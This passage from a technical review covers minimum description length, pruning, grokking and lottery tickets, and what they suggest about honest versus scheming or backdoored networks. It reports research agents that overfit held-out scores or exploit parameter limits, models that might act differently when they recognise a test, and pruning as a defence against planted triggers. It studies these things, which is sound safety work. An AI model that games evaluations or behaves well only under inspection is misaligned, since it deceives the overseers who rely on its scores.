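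Karpathy added a preference for simplicity by hand. In the instructions, he tells the agent that an improvement of 0.001 bits per byte is probably not worth 20 lines of "hacky" code. The agent should keep the same improvement if it comes from deleting code, and should also keep much simpler code that leaves the loss about the same. The rule doesn't specify exactly how much improvement justifies added complexity, so the agent has to judge for itself what counts as simple.

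This rule concerns the length of the training script, not the complexity of the trained network. Changing the number of layers from 8 to 80 adds one character to the script but makes the network far larger. In Abudy and colleagues' terms, the script specifies the architecture but not the values of the trained weights, which take up most of |H|. A short script can therefore produce a network with a complicated mechanism, including a dishonest one.

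A limit on the number of parameters doesn't necessarily create a preference for fewer either. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes agents that designed language models with at most 100 million parameters. After a network with 12 layers beat one with 16, an agent planned to try 10 layers. It made the layers wide enough to bring the total to about 98 million parameters. Staying further below the limit earned no reward, so the agent had reason to use nearly all the parameters it was allowed.

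Held-out data also become less reliable when an agent uses them repeatedly. If a classifier is tested on 10,000 held-out examples, the same reasoning as the Occam bound shows that, with 99% probability, its true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above its measured error. If researchers choose the best of 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, this margin grows to 2.4 points. An agent that learns only whether each experiment succeeded, and uses that to choose the next one, can follow a different path for every sequence of results. After 83 experiments, there are about 2^83 networks it might have tried, and the margin is 5.6 points. An agent that sees exact scores can adapt to the held-out set in even more ways.

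*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) addresses this risk in a different task. It compares two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, on writing a program that matches transcripts of Quran recitation to the correct verses. Both agents get the same starting code, instructions and budget. The paper's subtitle distinguishes "generalizers" from "metric-maximizers", since an agent can raise a fixed score either by solving the task or by fitting the examples used to compute it. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as one of its tasks, forbids its agent to change the evaluation code, the data or the time limit. This rule blocks the crudest ways to raise the score, but the agent can still overfit to the held-out text.

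According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy wants many agents to tune small models together and to move the most promising ideas to increasingly large ones. Design choices selected in short training runs could then carry over to much larger systems. Karpathy also expects the approach to work for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. In principle, that could include a score for honesty, such as how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. But the loop would keep any change that improved the score, whether it made the model more honest or only better at recognising the test.

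## Experiments that train networks to minimise description length

Karpathy's loop scores networks by |D:H| alone. A few research groups have instead selected them by |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the network's own description. On small artificial tasks, this has produced networks that follow an exact rule and are simple enough for people to read. Standard training on the same tasks usually produces networks that only approximate the rule.

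### Writing a network down in bits

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) applied this criterion to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Some of a recurrent network's connections carry a unit's value to the next step, which gives the network a memory.

The code starts with the number of units, then lists each unit's operation, bias and outgoing connections. Each connection has a target, a weight and one bit that marks whether it is recurrent. The code uses 0 bits for an operation that passes the input on unchanged, 4 bits for max(0, x), and 8 bits for a step function, which outputs only 0 or 1.

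Every weight is a signed fraction. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, with k ones and a zero to mark its length, followed by the k digits. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5. The weight 1 takes 7 bits. The weight 0.02234 from the first section, which equals 1117/50,000, takes 57.

The length of this code jumps up and down with small changes in a weight, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which evolves the structure and the weights together. It starts with 125,000 random networks that have no hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs). It repeatedly picks two networks at random, discards the one with the higher total number of bits, and replaces it with a slightly changed copy of the other. A change can add or remove a unit or a connection, alter a weight, or replace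 a unit's operation.

### A network that counts

One of the tasks uses the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The network has to predict each next symbol, including the marker that ends the string. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but after the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string with certainty.

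With 500 training strings, the longest of which had 22 a's, the search found a network with a single hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The network predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero. Lan and colleagues prove that its probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for strings of any length.

They also trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks. On strings with 23 to 1,023 a's, the best one correctly predicted 99.8% of the symbols that can be predicted with certainty. But a network that never predicted the end of a string would score about the same, because it would make only one mistake in each long string.

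To test how much the criterion mattered, Lan and colleagues repeated the search with four others. Two replaced the network's length with a standard penalty on large weights. L1 regularization adds up the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares. The losses below are in bits per symbol.

| The search minimises | Training loss | Test loss | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
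| network size alone | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| data fit alone | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| data fit and L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| data fit and L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| data fit and network size (MDL) | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

Minimising size alone gave an empty network, which assigns the same probability to all three symbols. Minimising the training loss alone gave a network with 126 hidden units that had picked up accidental patterns in the training strings. Its test loss is infinite because it gave a probability of zero to a symbol that then occurred. L1 and L2 kept the networks much smaller, but these also fitted the training strings better than the true rule does, and failed on longer ones. Only the MDL network reached the best possible loss on new strings. (Its test loss is lower than its training loss because the first b, which is hard to predict, makes up a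 smaller part of a long string.)

The search procedure was the same each time, so the differences come from the criterion. This supports the previous section's derivation that training loss alone never favours a smaller network.

The method also found exact solutions to several other tasks. For example, 400 pairs of numbers no greater than 20 were enough to produce a network that provably adds any two binary numbers. The best standard network got 79.4% of the test sums right.

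On other tasks, the search did not always find the best network. Matching two kinds of brackets requires remembering which bracket opened last. The best network the search found for this task had a total description length of 148,497 bits, but Lan and colleagues had built a correct network by hand that needed only 147,804. The method also did badly on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ when it had only 100 training strings. It got 68.6% of the symbols that can be predicted with certainty right, compared with 99.8% for the best standard network.

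A proof that covers every valid string rules out hidden triggers in those strings. But these networks, like digit classifiers, have no identifiable beliefs apart from their outputs, so the experiments provide no evidence about honesty. People could interpret the networks only because they were tiny.

### Why small weights are not simple weights

L1 and L2 might have failed only because the search was unlucky. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) examined this possibility by starting from a correct solution. They took a small LSTM, a recurrent network in which adjustable gates control what the memory keeps, and set its weights by hand so that it counts correctly and handles aⁿbⁿ strings of any length.

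They then trained networks of the same design under 3,360 combinations of settings. These included L1 and L2 regularisation, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping (ending training once the loss on held-out data stops improving). The best network was correct up to 72 a's, although no training string had more than 21. At 73, its count became inaccurate and it started to accept strings that were one b short. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the symbols that can be predicted with certainty right.

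Lan and colleagues compared the losses around the hand-built network with those around the best trained one. With a weak L1 penalty, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was 250, against about 17 near the trained one. With a weak L2 penalty, it was 37,200 against 42. Both penalties therefore strongly favoured the trained network, which fails. MDL favoured the hand-built network, with a total of 3,920 bits near it and 5,880 near the trained one. Under MDL, the hand-built network was also the best in its neighbourhood, whereas under L1 and L2 some of its neighbours had a lower loss but made mistakes.

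Removing the penalty didn't help either. One network trained without a penalty or early stopping reached a loss of 0.357, slightly below the hand-built network's 0.358, but got only 65% of the symbols that could be predicted with certainty right. A finite training set has accidental patterns, so a network can always lower its loss a little by fitting them.

The penalties fail because the correct network needs large weights. An LSTM's gates leak unless strong inputs hold them fully open or shut, so the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and 254. The L2 penalty is 16,129 for a weight of 127 but only about 0.0005 for a weight of 0.02234. The code uses 19 bits for 127 and 57 bits for 0.02234, because 127 is a short whole number.

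A small weight can also store a large amount of information in its digits. Lan and colleagues mention a way to pack a list of zeros and ones into one number, in which each 0 becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3 in base 4. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64 ≈ 0.86.

The resulting weight stays below 1 however long the list is, so its L1 penalty is always smaller than that of a weight of 1. Under the fraction code, the weight's description grows by about 8 bits per item, reaching about 800 bits for a list of 100 items. Gradient descent probably wouldn't find such an extreme encoding, but a network could use very precise weights in a milder way, for example to reproduce the exact frequencies in its training set.

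This matters for pruning because L1 tends to push weights to exactly zero and so prunes the network. Removing most of a network's connections doesn't limit how much the remaining ones can store.

Lan and colleagues explored only two random directions around each network, so a perfect network elsewhere could still be the minimum under L1 or L2. A network that makes mistakes could also have a lower MDL total than the hand-built one, though they think this is unlikely with a sensible code.

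Abudy and colleagues also trained networks on formal languages and found the same problem. With L1, L2 or no penalty, training failed to reach the correct solutions and even pushed networks away from them. MDL should do best on languages such as aⁿbⁿ because they have a short, exact rule, but tasks such as recognising a face or answering a question may have no such rule.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that a similar penalty can also harm transformers. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, made them worse at handling texts longer than those in training. Performance on long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps with weight decay and after 44,000 steps without it. The score on a long-text benchmark was 55% higher without weight decay, though it later fell as well. Dropout, another form of regularization, helped substantially,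 so only some kinds of regularization cause this harm.

### An objective that gradient descent can follow

A genetic search is impractical for networks with billions of weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) therefore constructs a measure of description length for transformers that changes smoothly with the weights. Weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few shared values, or if the network works equally well across a range of values.

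One experiment tested a description-length objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All the networks got every training example right, but their accuracy on longer strings differed. A network trained from random weights with the ordinary loss got 56.4% of the longer strings right. The new objective raised this only to 60.4%, and the resulting network took about 2.8 million bits to describe. When training started from a correct solution built by hand, the network took about 870 bits to describe and got every longer string right.

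The objective favoured the correct mechanism, whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent still didn't find it. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the shared values, which may have merged into a single cluster too early.

This gap between objective and search also affects the arguments about schemers. Training that penalises description length might not find the mechanism with the shortest description, whether that mechanism is honest or scheming.

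### How the amount of data changes the choice

In the formal languages, the simplest good solution is also the correct one. In other data, a shortcut may be simpler than the correct solution, and a third solution may be more complex but fit the training data better than either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which one a network will learn. Their ideal learner chooses the predictor p that minimises

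L(p) + N · D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor p, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per answer that p needs compared with the true probabilities. This is the usual MDL sum without the bits that every predictor needs because some answers are unpredictable. As in singular learning theory, more data can justify a more complex model, here because D(p) is counted once for every example.

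A network can learn to classify photographs of water birds and land birds in several ways. A shortcut uses the background, since water birds usually appear near water. A robust solution uses the bird itself, and works wherever the photograph comes from. A third solution identifies the photograph's environment, such as a particular collection, and combines the other features in whatever way works best there. This third solution predicts best in known environments but can fail in a new one.

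Suppose the three solutions have the following costs in bits.

| Solution | Model cost | Excess cost per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 50,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut | 500 | 0.30 | 800 | 15,500 | 300,500 |
| robust feature | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 4,500 | 52,000 |
| inferring the environment | 12,000 | 0.01 | 12,010 | 12,500 | 22,000 |

The robust feature takes 1,500 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.25 bits per example, so the learner switches to it at 1,500/0.25 = 6,000 examples. Inferring the environment takes another 10,000 bits and saves another 0.04 bits per example, so the learner starts doing this at 10,000/0.04 = 250,000 examples. The learner is robust only between 6,000 and 250,000 examples. It relies on the shortcut when it has less data and on features of the environments it happens to know when it has more.

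### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether the digit in each image was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the second, the colours were reversed. Some experiments also added a watermark to the edge of the image, drawn from a separate set of random patterns for each environment.

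The first scenario had no informative watermark, and three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels and coloured each digit to match the resulting label, which limited a network that used only shape to 85% accuracy. A network could do better by using the watermark to identify the environment and then reading the label from the colour, but this required learning 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment.

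To estimate L(p) for each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features so that a network could use only that one. They then added up the network's extra loss on new examples while it was still learning, an application of prequential coding. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for such estimates. It proves that a closely related sum is, on average, an upper limit on a trained network's description length if the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

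Marty and colleagues then trained networks on datasets of different sizes with all the features present. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. In the first scenario, the networks switched from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In the second, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and with larger datasets they relied on the watermark instead.

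The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. Making colour less reliable led networks to abandon it sooner, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, because they relied partly on both features around a switching point.

Marty and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how quickly a network learns it. Using this measure to predict which feature the same kind of network will learn is somewhat circular, a problem Carlsmith warned about with other measures. The prediction could still have been wrong, because they measured each feature separately and then predicted the outcome when the features competed. They tested only small networks with two hidden layers, since the estimates require training a new network for every dataset size.

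### Mechanisms that depend on context

A network that detects which environment it is in and then applies a different rule in each resembles a context-dependent policy. An AI system that behaved well only during inspections would need a similar structure. But Marty and colleagues did not test deception, and their networks used the watermark because it improved their answers in training.

A schemer would gain no such advantage over an honest model. If both gave the same answers in training, their totals would differ by the same number of bits however large N was. The outcome would depend only on which had the shorter description, and Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about which one that would be.

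The human simulator predicts what people believe, so when people make labelling mistakes, it reproduces them and has a lower excess cost than the direct translator. If the simulator also has the shorter description, the learner selects it at every N. If the translator has the shorter description, the learner selects the translator until there are enough examples for the simulator's lower excess cost to outweigh its extra bits. With the figures in the example, the learner would switch from a translator of 2,000 bits to a simulator of 12,000 bits after 250,000 examples if labelling mistakes added 0.04 bits per example to the translator's excess cost.

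Limiting the amount of data could therefore protect an honest mechanism in some cases, just as it kept Marty and colleagues' networks relying on shape. This protection would be weaker in a model that has already learned a lot. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the first stage of training on broad data, reduces the number of extra bits a complex solution requires because the model already contains some of the parts. If inferring the environment took 3,000 bits after pretraining instead of 12,000, and the other bit counts stayed the same, the second switch would come at 25,000 examples instead of 250,000. A language model that can already distinguish a test from ordinary use might need very few extra bits to act on the difference.

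## Experiments on pruning and generalization

Few engineers minimise description length directly. They usually simplify a trained network by magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. Pruned networks often do slightly better on new data than the originals. This doesn't necessarily show that simpler networks generalize better, because pruning also involves extra training, which can produce the same gain on its own when the labels are correct.

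### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Magnitude pruning usually proceeds in rounds:

1. Train the network.
2. Permanently set a fixed share of the remaining weights, often 20%, to zero, choosing those with the smallest absolute values.
3. Train the remaining weights again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about a third of the original weights after five rounds and 11% after ten. Pruning in rounds can reduce accuracy less than removing the same number of weights at once, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

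A weight's size is only a rough guide to its usefulness. In the bent network from the first section, the extra unit never affects a training answer, but its outgoing weight is 5. The connection that produces all the correct answers has a weight of only 1, so magnitude pruning would remove it first. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, can prevent this mistake. The training loss counteracts the shrinking only for weights that affect the training answers, so the unused weight of 5 would shrink towards zero.

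Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed the third step by resetting each remaining weight to its initial random value before retraining. They called the subnetworks that still learned well "winning tickets", because these had happened to start with favourable weights. In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of the weights, test accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained. In classifiers of small photographs, the best tickets were more than three points more accurate than the full networks. Both the tickets and the full networks eventually fitted their training data perfectly, so the tickets' advantage was in generalization.

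Frankle and Carbin then kept the structure of each ticket but drew new random starting weights. With 21% of its weights remaining, the digit classifier took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss as it had with the original starting weights, and was half a percentage point less accurate. How well an architecture learns can therefore depend on its starting weights.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the pruning experiment on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 84.9% with all the weights, 85.3% with 70% of them, 84.7% with 30% and 81.5% with 5%. Removing most of the weights did little harm, but the largest gain in accuracy from pruning was only 0.4 points.

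### Longer training or fewer weights?

A network that goes through ten rounds of pruning also trains for many times longer than the original. To separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of longer training, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) ran two controls in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. In one, they retrained networks on the same schedule as in pruning but removed no weights. In the other, they trained a series of increasingly narrow networks, each for the standard time.

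On ordinary data, networks that kept all their weights did as well as the best pruned ones, or better, when they were trained for longer. With VGG-16, a large image network, this held for every pruned version that kept more than 1% of its weights. The narrower networks did worse than the pruned ones on four of five benchmarks. The best pruned networks also had a lower training loss than the originals. Removing weights can't lower the minimum training loss a network can reach, but the original networks hadn't reached their minimum, and the extra training brought the pruned ones closer to it.

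The results changed when Jin and colleagues gave some training examples random wrong labels. Pruning then lowered VGG-16's test error by 5.2 percentage points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 points with 30%, and 34.6 points with 60%. Longer training without pruning did worse than pruning on 9 of 13 benchmarks, but the narrower networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones. An unpruned VGG-16 fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher. In the best pruned versions, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97. The pruned networks had too few weights to store all the wrong labels, so they mostly kept the general pattern.

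Jin and colleagues conclude that neither effect alone explains the benefits of pruning. Better accuracy after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned a simpler mechanism, unless the researchers also trained an unpruned network for just as long.

The results with wrong labels may not apply to the human simulator, which reproduces its labellers' mistakes. Jin and colleagues assigned the wrong labels at random, so a network had to memorise each one separately. But people who overlook a rigged camera make the same mistake every time, so a network can learn it as a rule, and limiting the number of weights does not necessarily suppress it.

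### When pruning makes overfitting worse

Pruning only partway can increase the harm from wrong labels. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained image networks with 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels wrong and removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. In most cases, test accuracy passed through four phases:

- While the network had weights to spare, pruning changed little.
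- As the network approached the point where it could only just fit its training labels, test accuracy fell, although training accuracy stayed high.
- At higher sparsity, usually above 90%, the network could no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose well above its original level.
- Eventually too few weights remained to represent the correct pattern, and both accuracies collapsed.

With more wrong labels, the fall began earlier and the best results generally came at higher sparsity. He and colleagues found the same curve when they removed weights at random, so it doesn't depend on a particular way of choosing them. They did not see the curve when all the labels were correct. The fall was also much weaker when they used the best test accuracy from any point in training instead of the final one, so stopping training early would avoid most of it.

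*SAFE* (2025) reports the same pattern for a different pruning method, ADMM, with 25% of the labels wrong. Accuracy fell until ADMM had removed 80% of the weights, rose sharply to 79% when it had removed 90%, and dropped to 77% at 95%. A method that also looked for flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, was 10 to 30 points more accurate. *SAFE* therefore concludes that sparsity alone is a poor remedy for wrong labels.

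This is a problem for any procedure that uses training loss to decide how far to prune. A natural rule is to remove weights until the loss begins to rise. With noisy labels, pruning then stops close to the worst point on the curve, where the network has just enough weights left to memorise the wrong labels. Reaching the better networks requires pruning further and accepting a higher training loss.

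The benefit also disappeared when He and colleagues lifted the restriction. They took highly pruned networks that had generalized well, restored the missing weights at zero, and continued training in small steps. The networks soon overfitted severely.

### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing, which Hubinger cites as evidence of low path dependence. Training accuracy is perfect before and after the jump, so researchers can watch training replace one mechanism with another that fits the training data equally well.

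Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to output the product of three of its 40 inputs, each either 1 or −1. It had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. Merrill and colleagues measured how many hidden units the network needed by removing the weakest until a prediction changed. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalize. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. The weights of these units had grown rapidly shortly before generalization began, while those of most other units shrank.

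Eight units are enough to check for each of the eight combinations of three inputs, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. But four units can do the job. If X is the sum of the three inputs, the product is

1 + 2·max(0, X − 1) − max(0, X + 1) − max(0, −X − 1).

Training replaced a complicated mechanism with a much simpler one, but it never reached this solution, which has the fewest units.

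Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on weight decay. Their networks minimised

L + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where L is the ordinary training loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower L further only by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. A mechanism is efficient if it produces a lot of confidence from small weights. If the general rule is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn, the network memorises first, and weight decay then gradually shifts its weights to the general rule.

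The general rule needs the same squared norm to reach a given level of confidence however many examples there are, while memorising needs a larger one with each new example. Suppose the rule needs 600 and memorising needs 0.4 per example. Memorising then needs a smaller norm than the rule below 1,500 examples and a larger one above that.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, which wraps around after 112. To measure how large the weights must be for memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. These networks needed larger weights for larger datasets, whereas networks that had learned the rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. When they took networks that added perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums, test accuracy fell almost to zero. The fall began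 at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Near that size, a network may also learn a mixture of memorisation and the rule. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, and one example reached 83%.

The sums in the small subset were all correct, so the networks lost the rule without being trained on any example that contradicted it. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could in principle replace a general mechanism in the same way.

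Weight decay doesn't favour the general rule on every task. Lan and colleagues' exact counting network needed large weights, and a penalty on squared weights favoured a network that miscounted long strings.

### Is the size of the weights the cause?

Recent experiments partly support the explanation based on weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the total weight norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two, and networks whose norm shrank faster generalized sooner. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all began to generalize at a similar norm. But a low norm early in training does not reliably predict generalization. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared 27 runs at a point when all had memorized the training data. Some runs that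 later generalized had larger norms than some that never did, though by the end of training the two groups' norms no longer overlapped.

Networks can also generalize while their weights grow. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for networks trained on addition and subtraction without weight decay, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results from 2023 and 2024, including one on handwritten digits. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent may favour efficient mechanisms in some other way.

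Small weights can help a network find the general rule, but the rule can work without them. Two experiments changed the weight norm directly. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm at chosen values throughout training and found that it determined how long generalization took, but that no fixed threshold determined whether it happened. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added an objective that pushed a network's internal representations towards the true structure of the task. This raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet the fastest run generalized 2.75 times sooner than the same network without the objective. Other runs stalled. When ordinary training followed the same norms without the objective, none of 15 runs generalized. Pushing the representations towards a false but consistent structure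 did not speed up generalization either.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, asked the same question about sparsity. They trained a network to add modulo 67, waited until it had generalized, removed 60% of its weights and reset the rest to their starting values. When they retrained this subnetwork, it generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data. Subnetworks taken from the memorizing stage did not generalize fully. Scaling down the starting weights of a full network to match the subnetwork's norm did not produce the same speed. Four other ways of pruning to the same sparsity before training, one of them random, did worse than not pruning, so the speed came from the particular connections that remained rather than their number.

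Specifying which 40% of 100,000 weights to keep takes about 97,000 bits, so the choice of connections can carry a lot of information. Minegishi and colleagues chose connections with the help of a network that had already learned to add, so the structure may have contained part of the solution from the start. In another experiment, they started with a network that had only memorised its training sums, left its weights unchanged, and trained a score for each connection to decide which ones to keep. Average test accuracy rose to 92%. Weight decay without pruning reached 100%, and combining pruning with weight decay gave the fastest improvement early on.

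### What pruned networks lose

A pruned network can match the original's average accuracy and still behave differently on particular inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the images for which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from the unpruned networks'.

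| Weights removed | Test accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The study's significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 classes flagged at 30% pruning are weak evidence of uneven harm. The 637 flagged at 90% pruning are far more than chance would produce. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

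The images with changed predictions were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore affects both unusual examples that are worth learning and labelling errors that a network would do better to ignore. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to damaged pictures. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on pictures with one type of visual noise was 40% lower than that of an unpruned network.

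The damage depends on how one simplifies the network. Hooker and colleagues also kept all the weights but stored each with 8 bits instead of 32. Accuracy was 76.46%, and only 119 classes changed unevenly, compared with 372 when they removed 70% of the weights. Rounding also gave a shorter description, since removing 70% of the weights leaves an average of 9.6 bits per original weight, even without counting the bits that record which ones remain.

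Jin and colleagues partly disagree. They found that pruning hurt performance on groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity. Narrower networks showed similar effects, so Jin and colleagues attribute the harm to small network size in general. Different training schedules may explain some of the disagreement, since Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks within a fixed amount of training, while Jin and colleagues retrained theirs after each round of pruning.

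Honest and dishonest mechanisms are also most likely to differ on rare inputs. Pruning might disable a hidden trigger, but it might equally remove a reporter's check for a tampered camera, with no visible effect on average accuracy.

### Looking for a subnetwork that ignores a shortcut

If a network has learned a shortcut, pruning might remove the shortcut and leave a better mechanism. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) found that networks that rely on a shortcut contain subnetworks that do not. One of their tests used coloured digits whose colour usually predicted the correct answer. They trained a network that relied on colour, then searched it for a set of connections that recognised digits by shape, and found one.

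However, Zhang and colleagues ran this search on data like those in the final test, where the shortcut no longer worked. On the original training data, a subnetwork that used colour would have scored well too, so the training loss would have given little reason to discard it. Their practical method does not use test-like data for the search. It trains the full network, looks for a sparse subnetwork that meets a chosen standard of robustness, and retrains that subnetwork from its original starting weights. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that when the search begins after training, the shortcut can cause it to discard features that would hold up in new conditions. It proposes limiting the number of weights throughout training instead, so that the network never has room for all the misleading features.

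Both approaches work best when the shortcut requires many weights. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple linear case in which the misleading information is spread over many inputs. A sparse classifier cannot use all of these inputs, so it does better than a dense one in new conditions, although the two are about equally accurate on familiar data. A limit on weights would not remove a shortcut that requires only a few, such as the brightness of the warehouse picture.

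None of these experiments measures honesty. Grokking makes a network more accurate but not more honest, because a network that has only memorised its sums does not represent the right answers to new ones. The network that classified digits by colour seems closer to a dishonest one, since it gave wrong answers while containing a subnetwork that could give right ones. But as Minegishi and colleagues note, Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a suitable search can find accurate subnetworks even among random, untrained weights. The search may therefore have created a truthful subnetwork rather than uncovered information the network already had. Researchers could distinguish the two with evidence that the unpruned network uses the same information elsewhere, for example to choose an action that makes sense only if its report is false.

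## Pruning networks with hidden triggers, and truthfulness after pruning

If dishonest behaviour depends on structure that a network doesn't need for its ordinary work, pruning should remove the dishonesty before it removes much ability. Researchers can test this by planting a hidden trigger in a network, pruning the network and checking whether the trigger still works. Because they planted the trigger, they know what to look for. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the network misbehaves.

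Let H(s) be the attack success rate after pruning a share s of the network, A(s) its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and c the accuracy of random guessing. The prediction is that, for moderate values of s,

H(s)/H(0) < (A(s) − c)/(A(0) − c).

This means that pruning removes a larger fraction of the hidden behaviour than of the ability. A fall in attack success alone would not be enough to show this, because a network with no weights left doesn't misbehave either. A ruined network would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance, so subtracting c keeps it from looking capable.

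### Dormant units in image networks

In an early test, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018, *Fine-Pruning*) planted triggers in three networks. A face recogniser misidentified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a sticky note on them, and a speech recogniser misclassified spoken digits accompanied by a certain noise. Earlier work had found that such triggers activate units that stay dormant on ordinary inputs, so the hidden behaviour seemed to use spare capacity.

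Liu and colleagues therefore ran each network on ordinary examples and recorded how active each unit in the last convolutional layer was. They removed the least active units first and stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first units removed did nothing on any input, so neither accuracy nor attack success changed. The next responded only to the trigger, so removing them reduced attack success but not accuracy. After that, pruning removed units that the network needed for ordinary inputs.

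Unlike magnitude pruning, this method would start by removing the bent toy network's extra unit, which is dormant on every training example. So whether pruning removes unused parts depends on how it ranks them.

Attack success fell sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units, while accuracy was still close to its original level. When the procedure stopped, attack success had fallen to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. These results fit the prediction well.

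Liu and colleagues then combined pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on ordinary examples. They called the combination fine-pruning.

| Network | Attack success before | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning | Accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
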